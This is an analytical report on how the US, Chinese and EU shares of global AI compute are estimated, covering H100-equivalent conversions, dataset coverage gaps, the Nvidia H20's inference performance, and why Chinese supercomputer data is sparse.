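# The US, Chinese and European Shares of Global AI Compute, and Why China's Is Hard to Count

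## What a country's share of AI compute measures

The United States hosts about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power, China about 15 percent and the European Union about 5 percent, according to a widely quoted estimate for March 2025. The figures come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, who searched public sources for large groups of AI chips and added up the speed of the ones they found. Analysts use numbers like these to judge how far ahead the United States is and whether its export controls (rules that restrict the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China) are working.

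The figures call for caution, partly because data is missing. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the capacity that existed at the time, and staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026), charting later data from Epoch AI, labelled the Chinese numbers as lower bounds. A "share of AI compute" can also reasonably mean several different things, and China's share depends on which definition the counter uses. The main counters are Epoch AI, a research institute that took part in the 2025 study and maintains its dataset; market research firms such as Omdia and IDC; and governments, which occasionally release a figure.

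### Chips, speed and precision

AI compute is the capacity of AI chips, as distinct from the general computing that runs websites and payrolls. An AI chip is a processor built for matrix arithmetic, the multiplication and addition that make up most of the work of a neural network. Nvidia's H100 is the standard example, and others include Google's TPU and the Ascend series from the Chinese company Huawei. Pilz and colleagues accepted a chip that was missing from their reference list if it handled the compact number formats used in AI, had circuits dedicated to matrix multiplication, had fast memory, and had already been used to train a notable model.

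Developers need that capacity for training and inference. Training produces a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its training data well. Inference runs the finished model for users, such as when a chatbot writes a reply. Training and inference make different demands on a chip, and this difference matters a lot for China.

The usual measure of speed is FLOP/s, arithmetic operations per second, and the figure is nearly always the manufacturer's rated maximum. An H100 is rated at about 990 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, according to the survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Precision is the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. Pilz and colleagues compare it to writing a sum of money down to the cent or rounding it to the nearest billion. The rounded version takes less memory and less work.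 AI training mostly used 32-bit numbers until the 2010s, moved to 16-bit late in that decade, and has since been moving to 8-bit. At 8-bit, the H100's rating doubles to about 1,980 trillion operations per second.

To add up chips of different makes, counters convert them all into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public database, uses this formula:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit speed ÷ the H100's peak 8-bit speed)

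Google's TPU v7 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. If a chip has no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed in the formula instead.

That last rule changes China's share by several percentage points. At 16-bit precision, the American systems in the 2025 dataset add up to 9.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s and the Chinese ones to 1.9 × 10²⁰, a ratio of a little under 5 to 1. In H100e, the same machines come to 850,000 and 110,000, a ratio of nearly 8 to 1. China's share of the combined total for the United States, China and the EU is 16 percent by the first measure and 11 percent by the second.

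China's share is lower in H100e than in 16-bit performance, probably because of the type of chip. The Chinese systems have about 1,730 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s for each H100e, while the American systems have about 1,070 trillion, close to a real H100. A chip with no 8-bit mode needs 1,980 trillion to count as one H100e. Most of the Chinese capacity in the dataset was therefore probably on chips without a faster 8-bit mode, which the H100e formula counts at half weight. The 15 percent figure uses 16-bit performance. Pilz and colleagues chose that precision because they could not tell when developers had begun to train in 8-bit on a large scale. As 8-bit work spreads, China's lower H100e share becomes the more relevant figure.

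### Hosted, owned or used

In their 2025 study, Pilz and colleagues assigned each system to the country where it is located, which gives a hosted share. An owned share counts chips by the home country of the company that owns them, and a used share counts them by the home country of the companies that can run work on them. The researchers caution that a system's location does not necessarily determine who uses it or who owns it.

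American companies often build data centres abroad. Suppose an American cloud company opens one in the EU with 50,000 H100e of chips and runs its own models there. The site would double the EU's hosted total in the 2025 dataset, which was also 50,000 H100e, without adding to the compute that European companies own or use.

If the same chips are in Malaysia, still under an American owner, and a Chinese company rents them over the network, then Malaysia hosts them, the United States owns them and China uses them, so China's hosted share includes none of them. Such arrangements exist on a large scale. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, treats a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor, linked to TikTok's parent ByteDance and the American company Oracle, as the biggest variable in its tally of chips that China reaches remotely. In April 2026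 ChinaTalk put remote access at more than a third of all the compute China could use. Its *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from November, lowers that to about a fifth.

Ownership is easier to trace, because chip sellers and their biggest customers publish accounts. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that five American hyperscalers (the very large cloud and internet companies Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. This is close to 75 percent only by coincidence, because it includes the five companies' chips in every country and excludes all other American owners. The hyperscalers also rent out much of their compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic get most of theirs this way. A count by ownership attributes this rented compute to the hyperscalers rather than to the AI developers using it.

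For China, an ownership count is incomplete for a different reason. Epoch AI's database of owners excludes smuggled chips, which are export-controlled chips brought into the country without a licence. Epoch separately gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled through 2025, which would be roughly a third of all China's compute.

The used share is arguably what most people want to know, and it is the hardest of the three to get. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* presents a count by user, but it covers only five developers. All five are American, so the count can be used to compare OpenAI with Google DeepMind but not to work out China's national share.

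### All the chips so far, or this year's

A country's share also depends on the date and the period measured. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports a newer estimate, built from customs records and Chinese production data, that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Those shares are cumulative. The investment newsletter Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week* relays the US share of new compute, which was 60 to 63 percent in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 percent in 2025, and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. Quoted US shares of 72 and 78 percent may therefore come from the same data.

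Epoch AI estimates that the amount of new capacity sold doubles about every nine months. Running totals therefore go out of date quickly, because recent deliveries soon outweigh all earlier ones combined. A country that falls behind for two years will have a smaller share of the total, even if it keeps all its chips running.

*AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains that Epoch AI's sales figures can also include chips that have been sold but not yet installed. The wait can last weeks or months. In a market that doubles in nine months, this is enough to inflate the apparent capacity of whoever bought most recently.

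### Rated speed and achieved speed

No chip reaches its rated maximum in real work. When Pilz and colleagues estimated how large a system a training run needs, they assumed that the chips achieve 40 percent of that maximum. If every country's chips fell short by the same proportion, the shares would not change, but they become inaccurate when some countries' chips fall further short than others'.

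Huawei's Ascend 910C was the main Chinese-designed AI chip of 2025. You et al. found no published 8-bit rating for it, so they doubled the 16-bit rating to get 1,500 to 1,600 trillion operations per second, or almost 0.8 of an H100. But *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek concluded the 910C performs only 60 percent as well as an H100. If they are right, counts based on rated speed overstate the 910C by about a third. The 60 percent figure is only one result, though, and better software could narrow the gap.

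Counts of installed chips also include idle ones. A ChinaTalk estimate that works backwards from demand for AI services in China assumes that only about 20 percent of the country's installed chips are running at any given moment. The author gives a range of 10 to 30 percent and acknowledges how much of this rests on conversations. Converting the estimate into a share would require an American figure calculated on the same basis.

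### The H20, a chip that counts for little and does a lot

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the United States tightened its export controls in October 2023. The rules limited arithmetic speed but not memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from its memory, so Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic speed and kept its bandwidth high. Architects' Tech Alliance's *Analysis of Nvidia's China‑Specific Cut‑Down GPUs* lists the H20 at 296 trillion operations per second in 8-bit and 148 trillion in 16-bit, with a memory bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes per second, higher than the H100's 3.35.

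The H20's rating of 296 is about 15 percent of the H100's roughly 1,980, so each H20 counts as about 0.15 H100e. ChinaTalk, drawing on Epoch AI's data, estimates that Chinese customers bought 1,495,352 H20s before sales stopped in April 2025. Those chips equal about 224,000 H100e.

That H100e value is fair for training but may be far too low for inference. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for every token the chip has to read all of the model's weights from memory. A small model with 8 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 16 gigabytes. An H100 can read that much about 209 times a second, which limits it to about 209 tokens a second for a single user, while an H20 can reach about 250. The arithmetic for those tokens uses less than 1 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed, which is what H100e measures.

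Arithmetic speed matters more when a chip serves many users at once, because it can read the weights once and use them for everyone. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) estimates that arithmetic replaces memory as the limit on one version of the H100 at about 214 operations per byte read. The same calculation for the H20, dividing arithmetic speed by memory bandwidth, gives only 37. On rated figures alone, and ignoring the memory that each conversation takes up, the H20 is faster until roughly 40 users share the chip, after which the H100 overtakes it and eventually becomes more than six times as fast.

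So claims about the H20's performance need to specify the task. Before the chip entered mass production, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) wrote in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent* that it would be over 20 percent faster than the H100 at language-model inference. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that argued for banning the chip, gives the same 20 percent. So does ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20*, which adds that the wait between tokens is 25 percent shorter when few users share the chip. The 20 percent figure matches the H20's advantage in rated bandwidth almost exactly. But chips can also fall short of their rated bandwidth. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured models of 7 to 8 billion weights serving one user at a time, and found that the H100 reached only 27 percent of its rated bandwidth. A chip that uses so little of its bandwidth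 wouldn't gain much from having a fifth more.

Still, the choice of measure greatly changes China's apparent share. ChinaTalk compares its estimate with a world total of 20 million H100e, also from Epoch AI. Measured by arithmetic speed, the H20s are about 1 percent of that total. Measured by memory bandwidth, each H20 is worth 1.2 H100s, so together they are worth almost 1.8 million, and their share of the world total rises to about 8 percent. This somewhat overstates China's share, because a consistent recount would rerate everyone's chips. Nvidia's H200, essentially an H100 with better memory, would count for about 40 percent more. If every other chip in the world gained as much, the H20s' share would be 6 percent, still more than five times their share by arithmetic speed.

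According to Banyan Hill's summary of Epoch AI's results, China received 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number between 2022 and June 2026, but less than 10 percent of the computing power. Much of the difference is real, because slower chips do less, but some of it arises because the computing power figure counts only arithmetic.

Memory bandwidth would be a poor replacement as the single measure. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* notes that some chips, such as Groq's, have their memory built into the processor. Counting only the separate high-bandwidth memory used by most AI chips would give such chips a score of zero, though they move data about 15 times as fast as a leading Nvidia chip. The speed of connections between chips also matters. The H800, an earlier Nvidia model for China, was an H100 with slower connections to other chips, but it counts as a full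 H100 in H100e.

In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index that accounts for memory and for communication between chips. The world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by that index, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. The 75 and 15 percent figures and ChinaTalk's totals are all based on arithmetic speed, so they are a better guide to who can train large models than to who can serve them to users.

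## The count of AI supercomputers behind the 75 and 15 percent figures

The 75 and 15 percent figures come from a list of AI supercomputers that four researchers from Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI compiled up to 1 March 2025. They analysed the list in a paper that April.

Pilz and colleagues made their own list because the existing ones were a bad fit. The best-known ranking of supercomputers, the Top500, depends on owners to submit their machines and to run a test called LINPACK, which solves linear equations using 64-bit numbers. Cloud companies have little reason to interrupt paid work to run the test, and Chinese owners stopped submitting in 2022. LINPACK scores are also a poor guide to AI performance. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku get similar scores, but Eagle, which runs on H100s, is almost seven times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic. According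 to Pilz and colleagues, some market research firms and trade publications sell subscribers access to databases of AI systems but usually don't disclose their methods.

### Which machines qualify

The study defines an AI supercomputer as a system of AI chips on one continuous campus that could support the training of a large model. To qualify, a system needed, on the day it started running, at least 1 percent of the rated performance of the world's leading system. The researchers compared systems by their highest rating at 32-, 16- or 8-bit precision.

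The threshold rises as the leading system grows. It was below 1,000 H100e until August 2024 and had reached 2,000 by March 2025, when the leader was Colossus, a 200,000-chip system owned by Elon Musk's xAI. For systems built after 2024, Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) gives a flat minimum of 1,000 H100s. A threshold like this excludes more capacity in a country that spreads its chips over many small sites than in one that concentrates them.

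The researchers considered other boundaries before settling on the campus. Counting single buildings would have split up systems that span several. A fixed radius would have required exact locations, which they mostly didn't have. Setting no distance limit would have required details of the network between sites, which owners almost never publish. The researchers also did not require a fast internal network, because an owner can add one later for 10 to 20 percent of the system's cost, so some of the "AI supercomputers" may never have trained a large model.

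### How the researchers found them

Most of the search was automated. A program ran Google searches for terms such as "AI supercomputer", "GPU cluster" and "H100 cluster", one 12-day window at a time, from January 2019 to March 2025. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip Nvidia makes.) It kept the top 10 to 30 results for each term. The researchers also searched country by country for each year. The searches returned over 20,000 web pages. OpenAI's GPT-4o model extracted the names and chip counts of any systems mentioned. Removing duplicates left about 2,500 candidates. The researchers collected further details through Perplexity, an AI search service, and checked the candidates by hand.

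The Top500 was still useful as a source of entries. It lists processor cores rather than chips, but each model of chip has a fixed number of cores, so dividing by that number gives the chip count. For example, Germany's Jupiter is listed with 3,106,752 accelerator cores, which at 132 cores per chip is 23,536 chips. Other entries came from Epoch AI's dataset of notable AI models, results submitted to the MLPerf speed benchmark, and a site that lists GPUs for rent.

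For China, two Chinese-language analysts ran targeted searches, and the team drew on published compilations of Chinese systems. The researchers withheld the details of this method and anonymised the Chinese entries to protect their sources. Chinese announcements were harder to use because they often left out the type and number of chips, gave a performance figure without stating the numerical precision, or counted server racks. Some gave one total for a computing zone made up of several data centres.

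The search terms included the names of three Nvidia chips, the V100, A100 and H100, but not the H20 or any Huawei chip. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that this may have slightly raised their coverage of those three.

### From 825 entries to national totals

The raw dataset had 825 entries. The researchers removed:

- 99 that fell outside the definition, 85 of them because they were too small
- 92 possible duplicates
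- 36 that were not, or might not be, on a single site
- 15 whose existence was less than "likely"
- 113 that were still only planned in March 2025

This left 470 systems, of which 389 had started running in 2019 or later. When an owner upgraded a system, the new version replaced the old one in the totals. The sums for March 2025 were:

| | 16-bit FLOP/s | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.1 × 10²⁰ | 850,000 |
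| China | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 110,000 |
| European Union | 5.6 × 10¹⁹ | 50,000 |

The United States leads China by a factor of 4.8 in 16-bit performance and 7.7 in H100e. The lead is larger in H100e because that measure gives only half credit to systems without an 8-bit rating.

For example, Tesla's Cortex cluster in Epoch AI's public version of the data has 50,000 H100s. Together they are rated at 4.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s at 16 bits and twice that at 8 bits, so the cluster counts as 50,000 H100e. An anonymised Chinese system has almost the same 16-bit rating, 5 × 10¹⁹, but no 8-bit rating, so it counts as about 25,000 H100e, which the table rounds to 30,000.

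A chip with a blank in the 8-bit column may still have an 8-bit mode, because the owner may have published only one number. According to Epoch AI's field definitions, the dataset has a 16-bit rating for 442 of 482 records but an 8-bit rating for only 237. Epoch AI also warns there that H100e "isn't a well defined measurement". If some of the Chinese systems run on Nvidia chips with a faster 8-bit mode, the 7.7 ratio is too high.

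The paper's text puts total US performance at "almost 9 times larger than in China", which matches neither column. The same sentence puts the United States at 17 times the EU, which matches the H100e column, so the 9 was presumably meant as an H100e ratio too. But the H100e ratio for China is 7.7, which doesn't round to almost 9. The number may be a mistake or left over from an earlier version of the data. The 4.8 ratio is the better one to quote alongside the 75 and 15 percent, since those shares are also in 16-bit performance.

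### Entries that move the total

The count includes so few systems that a single one can noticeably change the shares. Colossus is rated at 1.98 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, slightly more than all the Chinese systems combined. Without it, the US share would be about 70 percent and China's about 19. The researchers could not confirm that its second half was running before mid-February 2025, two weeks ahead of their cut-off, although some evidence suggested it was running in December.

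The evidence for some other large American entries is weak. OpenAI is listed as using a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Goodyear, Arizona, but according to the dataset's notes, almost all the information about it is inference and rumour. Oracle is listed as having a cluster of 65,536 H200s, but according to the notes, it may only have been advertising the size it could build. Both entries are labelled "Likely", which was enough to pass the filter. Together they come to 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, a little less than the Chinese total. If neither cluster existed as described, the American total would be 3.9 times the Chinese total instead of 4.8 times.

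The single-site rule excludes much of China's computing power. Epoch AI's public table includes three operating Chinese entries that it marks as confirmed but not as single clusters. Their 16-bit ratings are 5, 4 and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, together more than half of the Chinese total that was counted. The largest American entry marked the same way is much smaller, with 32,000 chips at the cloud company Lambda Labs. Including all four would reduce the American lead to about 3.1 times. That may overstate China's share, because some of the chips in the Chinese entries could also appear in the dataset as individual systems. Still, the rule makes sense for a study of the largest training machines but much less sense for a national total, since chips at separate sites still add to a country's computing power.

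### Whether 10 to 20 percent is a representative sample

Pilz and colleagues "believe the overall distribution remains broadly representative". Low coverage isn't a problem in itself. A random tenth of the world's AI chips would give excellent estimates of national shares. But these chips are in the dataset because an owner announced them, or because a journalist or analyst found out about them, and the chance of that varies enormously. The researchers compared their counts with public estimates of how many chips manufacturers had made and how many the largest companies owned:

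| | Public estimate | In the dataset | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By chip** | | | |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 2.5–4.5 million | 830,000 | 20–37% |
| Nvidia A100 | 1.5–3 million | 234,000 | 8–16% |
| AMD MI300 | 400,000 | 72,000 | 18% |
| Google TPUs | over 4 million | 95,000 | under 4% |
| Nvidia H800 and A800 | over 200,000 | 2,000 | under 1.5% |
| Nvidia H20 | 1 million | 0 | 0% |
| **By company** | | | |
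| Meta | 350,000 | 149,000 | 43% |
| Microsoft | 475,000–855,000 | 118,000 | 14–25% |
| Google (H100s only) | 170,000 | 8,000 | 5% |
| ByteDance | 310,000 | 8,000 | 3% |
| Amazon's cloud division | 200,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Apple | 180,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Tencent | 230,000 | 0 | 0% |

The public estimates are rough, and the researchers say some contradict each other. (Dividing the H100 counts in the table gives 18 to 33 percent, a little below the printed range.) But no plausible error in them would make the coverage even. Nvidia and AMD sell to many customers and like to publicise big installations, while Google runs most of its TPUs for itself and has little reason to report more than a few. The H20 figure is zero partly because the researchers left out 30,000 H20s that DeepSeek probably owned, as they weren't sure the chips were in one place.

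These gaps bias the shares in opposite directions. The American total is too low because it is missing TPUs, Amazon and Apple, and the Chinese total is too low because it is missing H20s, H800s, ByteDance and Tencent. The two errors may largely cancel, but the researchers' method of collecting the data doesn't guarantee that.

On the company figures alone, the dataset covers Chinese chips much less completely than American ones. It includes 8,000 of the 540,000 chips held by ByteDance and Tencent, or 1.5 percent, compared with 17 to 21 percent for the six American companies (the five above plus the cloud company CoreWeave). If those rates held for each country's whole stock, China would have more AI compute than the United States.

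### The comparison with IDC's total for China

What rules that out is an outside estimate of everything in China. IDC, the market research firm, published annual totals of Chinese 16-bit performance, and Pilz and colleagues set their own totals against them:

| End of year | Dataset (FLOP/s) | IDC (FLOP/s) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.05 × 10¹⁹ | 7.50 × 10¹⁹ | 14% |
| 2021 | 1.88 × 10¹⁹ | 1.55 × 10²⁰ | 12% |
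| 2022 | 3.46 × 10¹⁹ | 2.60 × 10²⁰ | 13% |
| 2023 | 4.18 × 10¹⁹ | 4.17 × 10²⁰ | 10% |
| 2024 | 1.46 × 10²⁰ | 7.25 × 10²⁰ | 20% |

The dataset has almost none of the chips that Nvidia made for China, yet it has a fifth of China's computing power. This is partly because many Chinese entries list a performance figure but no chip type, so a count by chip leaves them out. H20s are also slow at arithmetic. A million of them come to about 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, only a fifth of IDC's total.

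True coverage may be higher than the table shows, because IDC's total probably includes systems too small for the study. It could also be lower, because a market researcher like IDC could easily miss smuggled chips. If IDC's total for 2024 was half the real one, coverage was 10 percent, not 20.

The researchers could not find a comparable total for any other country, so they could not check the US count in the same way. Another test covers both countries. For about half of the world's 25 largest known training runs, the dataset contains a machine that the developer used or could plausibly have used. For the largest Chinese runs, the share is about two thirds. This is reassuring about coverage of the biggest machines, though some were in the dataset only because of reports about the training run itself. The test provides little evidence about coverage of the far larger number of chips that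 serve users.

China's share in the dataset was about 20 percent at the start of 2019, rose to about 40 percent by early 2022 and then fell to 15 percent. Pilz and colleagues are unsure whether the peak was real or an artefact of low coverage. According to IDC's totals, they had found only 12 percent of Chinese capacity at the end of 2021, so unusually good coverage of China can't explain the peak, though unusually poor coverage of American systems might.

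Part of the peak also comes from one machine, Sunway OceanLight, which was the world's leading system in the dataset in mid-2021. It was rated at 5.95 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, nearly a third of the Chinese total at the end of that year. The researchers were unsure whether to include it because its processors mainly do the work of ordinary CPUs. Without it, China's share at the peak would have been about 31 percent.

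During 2024, China's total in the dataset grew 3.5-fold, while IDC's total for China grew 1.7-fold, so the dataset's coverage of Chinese systems roughly doubled. If coverage had stayed at 10 percent, China's share in March 2025 would have been 8 or 9 percent instead of 15.

### What unequal coverage does to the American lead

The effect of uneven coverage on the ratio is simple to calculate:

true ratio = 4.8 × (coverage of China ÷ coverage of the United States)

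If the dataset covers the same share of each country's chips, the ratio stays at 4.8, whether that share is 10 percent or 20. If it covers 10 percent of one country's chips and 20 percent of the other's, the ratio halves or doubles. The shares below also assume 15 percent coverage for the rest of the world.

| US coverage | Chinese coverage | US lead over China | US share | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
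| 20% | 10% | 2.4 times | 63% | 26% |
| Equal | Equal | 4.8 times | 75% | 15–16% |
| 15% | 20% | 6.4 times | 78% | 12% |
| 10% | 20% | 9.6 times | 84% | 9% |

Epoch AI warns that a country's actual share "could easily differ by 5 or more percentage points". For the United States and China, the range is about 10 points in either direction.

The third row uses Epoch AI's best guesses for coverage, about 15 percent for major American companies and about 20 percent for China. The 15 percent coverage figure is uncertain. Removing ByteDance and Tencent from the average would raise it, and adding TPUs, where coverage is far lower, would lower it. On balance, the checks suggest that the dataset found a larger fraction of China's compute than of America's, and that its 15 percent share for China was therefore too high. The later estimate from customs and production data, which put China's share at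 about 10 percent, also suggests this.

The ranking of the two countries is much safer than the size of the gap. To bring them level, the dataset would need 4.8 times better coverage of the United States than of China, for example 20 percent against 4. IDC's total would then have to be too low by a factor of about six. (The dataset's Chinese total for March 2025 already equals 26 percent of IDC's figure for the end of 2024.)

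### How others have used the figure

The wording first became inconsistent in the researchers' own publications. The paper's abstract gives the American share of "total performance in our dataset", but its conclusion puts about 75 percent of *global* AI supercomputer performance in the United States. In a summary for Epoch AI's website, Pilz, Rahman and colleagues wrote both that the United States owns about 75 percent and that it hosts 75 percent. Only "hosts" is right, because the dataset records where systems are. The coverage estimate is in a chart caption.

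Epoch AI updated the shares a few months later, using 417 clusters. The United States then had 74.5 percent, China 14.1, the EU 4.8, Norway 1.8 and Japan 1.4. These figures reached the US Federal Reserve in October 2025, when *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (Haag, 2025) described the United States as "controlling an estimated 74 percent of global high-end AI compute". A note under the chart gives the coverage of 10 to 20 percent. An appendix calls indicators of China's high-end compute unreliable and adds that smuggling may lead to underestimates. Readers who reach the appendix get a fair account, but the main text gives the shares with no warning beside them. It also uses the word "controlling", which is a claim about power, although the shares only measure where the compute is located.

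In early 2026 the bank MUFG omitted these caveats when it told clients that the United States "currently controls about 75%" of frontier AI compute, in a chart credited to Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) labels the data "2025-26 estimates", although the 75 and 15 percent figures describe March 2025. Epoch AI's estimated growth rate implies that the world's stock of AI compute had roughly doubled by early 2026.

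*The Compute Coalition*, a paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy published by the Carnegie Endowment in June 2026, defines the 75 percent figure more carefully, dating it to 2025 and describing the chips as located in the United States. But the passage doesn't mention the dataset's coverage, and just before the 75 percent figure it reports that Google holds roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute. Google does much of its computing on TPUs, and the dataset behind the 75 percent figure contains fewer than 4 percent of them, so the two figures can't have come from the same count, though both could be roughly right.

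Epoch AI had renamed the dataset by September 2025. In *GPU Clusters*, Pilz, Rahman and colleagues attributed the change to the dataset's broad coverage, which includes many clusters that do work unrelated to AI. Epoch AI has since marked the dataset as deprecated and directs readers to a newer database of data centres that draws on satellite images. For national shares, it now maintains a database of chip imports, last updated on 12 November 2026.

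## Why Chinese systems are unnamed in public data

Every Chinese entry in Epoch AI's public table is anonymous because Epoch AI removed the names. Chinese owners have also become more secretive about their machines, and much of what they still announce is too vague to convert into a number of chips. Removing the names makes China's 15 percent share harder to check but doesn't change it. Secrecy lowers the share, and vague announcements can push it up or down.

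### Names the researchers removed

Pilz and colleagues publish all their data on systems outside China and Hong Kong. For systems inside, they remove the names and source links and round the values to one significant figure. They keep the full records private to protect the sources. The paper also omits their search method and the names of the Chinese compilations they used. They call this a precaution, because some Chinese web pages cited in earlier public reports were later censored or replaced with malware.

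The two entries compared earlier, which are almost the same size, show the difference:

| | Tesla's Cortex | A Chinese system |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Cortex | Removed |
| Links to sources | Listed | Removed |
| 16-bit performance | 4.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s |
| H100e | 50,000 | 30,000 |

The rounding causes limited error. A published figure of 5 × 10¹⁹ could represent anything from 4.5 to 5.5 × 10¹⁹, an error of up to about 10 percent. The error is largest when the first digit is small. For example, a system of 1.5 × 10¹⁹ is rounded to 2 × 10¹⁹, which is a third too high. Over dozens of systems, most of these errors cancel out.

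Losing the names and links matters more, because a reader can't tell whether two Chinese entries describe the same machine, whether the source was an operator's report or a construction plan, or what precision the researchers assumed. A reader can check the evidence for an American entry, and may find that it is mostly rumour, as with OpenAI's supposed cluster in Arizona. Chinese entries still have labels such as "confirmed", but readers have to trust them without seeing the evidence.

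An Epoch AI staff member checked most of the Chinese systems a second time, and researchers can request the search method. Protecting the sources is a good reason to withhold them, but without them outsiders can't audit the least certain part of the count.

### Why Chinese owners went quiet

Chinese supercomputer owners used to publish a lot about their machines. *2018 年中国高性能计算机性能 TOP100 排行榜* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2018) ranked China's 100 fastest machines and listed the top one, Sunway TaihuLight, with its maker, its site in Wuxi, its 40,960 processors and their clock speed. In the 2024 edition, the top machine appears only as a "Supercomputing center host system, heterogeneous many-core processor", according to insideHPC's *Trying to Read China's New Top 100 Supercomputing List* (2025). The 2024 list includes none of China's exascale machines, which perform at least 10¹⁸ 64-bit operations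 per second.

Between those two editions, the United States placed much of the Chinese supercomputing sector on its Entity List, which bars suppliers from selling US-controlled goods to listed organisations without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) describes the first steps. In 2015 the bureau added China's National University of Defense Technology, which had used American processors in supercomputers that the bureau believed supported nuclear weapons simulations. In June 2019 it added the manufacturer Sugon, three chip companies linked to Sugon, and a computing institute in Wuxi owned by a research arm of the Chinese military.

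The bureau added seven more organisations in April 2021, including the national supercomputing centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021) says they were added because they were involved in building supercomputers for military users, military modernisation or weapons of mass destruction programmes. In both years the bureau adopted a presumption of denial, meaning it would normally refuse a licence. In March 2023 the United States also blacklisted Inspur, another major manufacturer.

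Part of the 2019 case against Sugon was that the company had "publicly acknowledged a variety of military end uses". Other owners of Chinese systems could reasonably conclude that publicity was dangerous.

Chinese entries on the Top500 then dwindled. The counts below come from CDRinfo, TechSpot, DIGITIMES and the Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026).

| Top500 list | Chinese systems |
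|---|---|
| Late 2019 | 227 |
| November 2022 | 162 |
| June 2023 | 134 |
| November 2024 | 62 |
| June 2026 | 30 |

Sources disagree on when China stopped submitting systems to the list. Pilz and colleagues give 2022, Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) gives 2023, and Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* gives around 2021. The dates probably differ because owners held back their flagship machines first. Two exascale systems, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, became known through scientific papers but never joined the list. Owners kept submitting smaller systems for longer, and TechSpot found one new Chinese entry in 2023.

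Old machines drop off the Top500 as faster ones arrive, and Chinese owners were no longer submitting replacements, so the falling count doesn't mean that China was running fewer supercomputers. China kept building them. *China Publishes Its Own Top 100 Supercomputer List*, a Tom's Hardware analysis of the 2023 domestic ranking, reports that 21 of the top 50 machines date from 2021 to 2023.

The best evidence for why Chinese systems go unnamed is second-hand. According to Tom's Hardware, researchers in China told Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the Top500 list, that they were barred from submitting their machines, and he attributes the gaps to a wish to avoid American attention. Absence from the list proves little by itself, since the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois also boycotts it, according to The Next Platform (2025).

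Owners of AI chips had another reason to keep quiet after October 2022, when the United States began restricting sales of the chips themselves. Anyone running smuggled H100s has a clear reason to hide them. Pilz and colleagues suggest that owners of the A800 and H800, which Chinese companies bought legally, may also want to avoid scrutiny. This is plausible, since the United States tightened its rules in 2023 and again in 2024, and publicizing a large legal purchase might prompt further restrictions. But it is an inference from incentives, and nobody has measured how many clusters go undisclosed for this reason.

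China returned to the TOP500 in June 2026 with LineShine, a machine at the Shenzhen centre sanctioned in 2021. It entered in first place with 2.198 exaflops (2.198 × 10¹⁸ operations per second) in 64-bit arithmetic, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). It uses Chinese-designed general-purpose processors and no separate AI chips, so disclosing it exposed few foreign parts that Washington could cut off. Even so, the centre has not said who designed or manufactured the processors. In November, TOP500 (2026) still ranked LineShine first and reported no other big system from China.

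LineShine is also weak evidence of how much AI compute China has. It reached 7.92 exaflops on a mixed-precision test that is closer to AI work, and came fourth. xAI's Colossus had a rated 16-bit speed of 198 exaflops in early 2025, 25 times LineShine's result. This comparison overstates Colossus's lead, because a machine never reaches its rated speed in a test, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

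### Announcements that can't be turned into chips

Chinese organisations still announce many computing centres, but often without the details needed to count their compute. Suppose a city announces a centre with 1,000 petaflops (10¹⁸ operations per second) and doesn't state the precision. If the figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, the centre is equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. If it is for 8-bit, the centre is equivalent to about 500, which is below Epoch AI's current minimum. The range is wider still if the figure could be for 64-bit arithmetic. El Capitan, an American government machine, scores 9.2 times as high on the mixed-precision test as on the 64-bit one.

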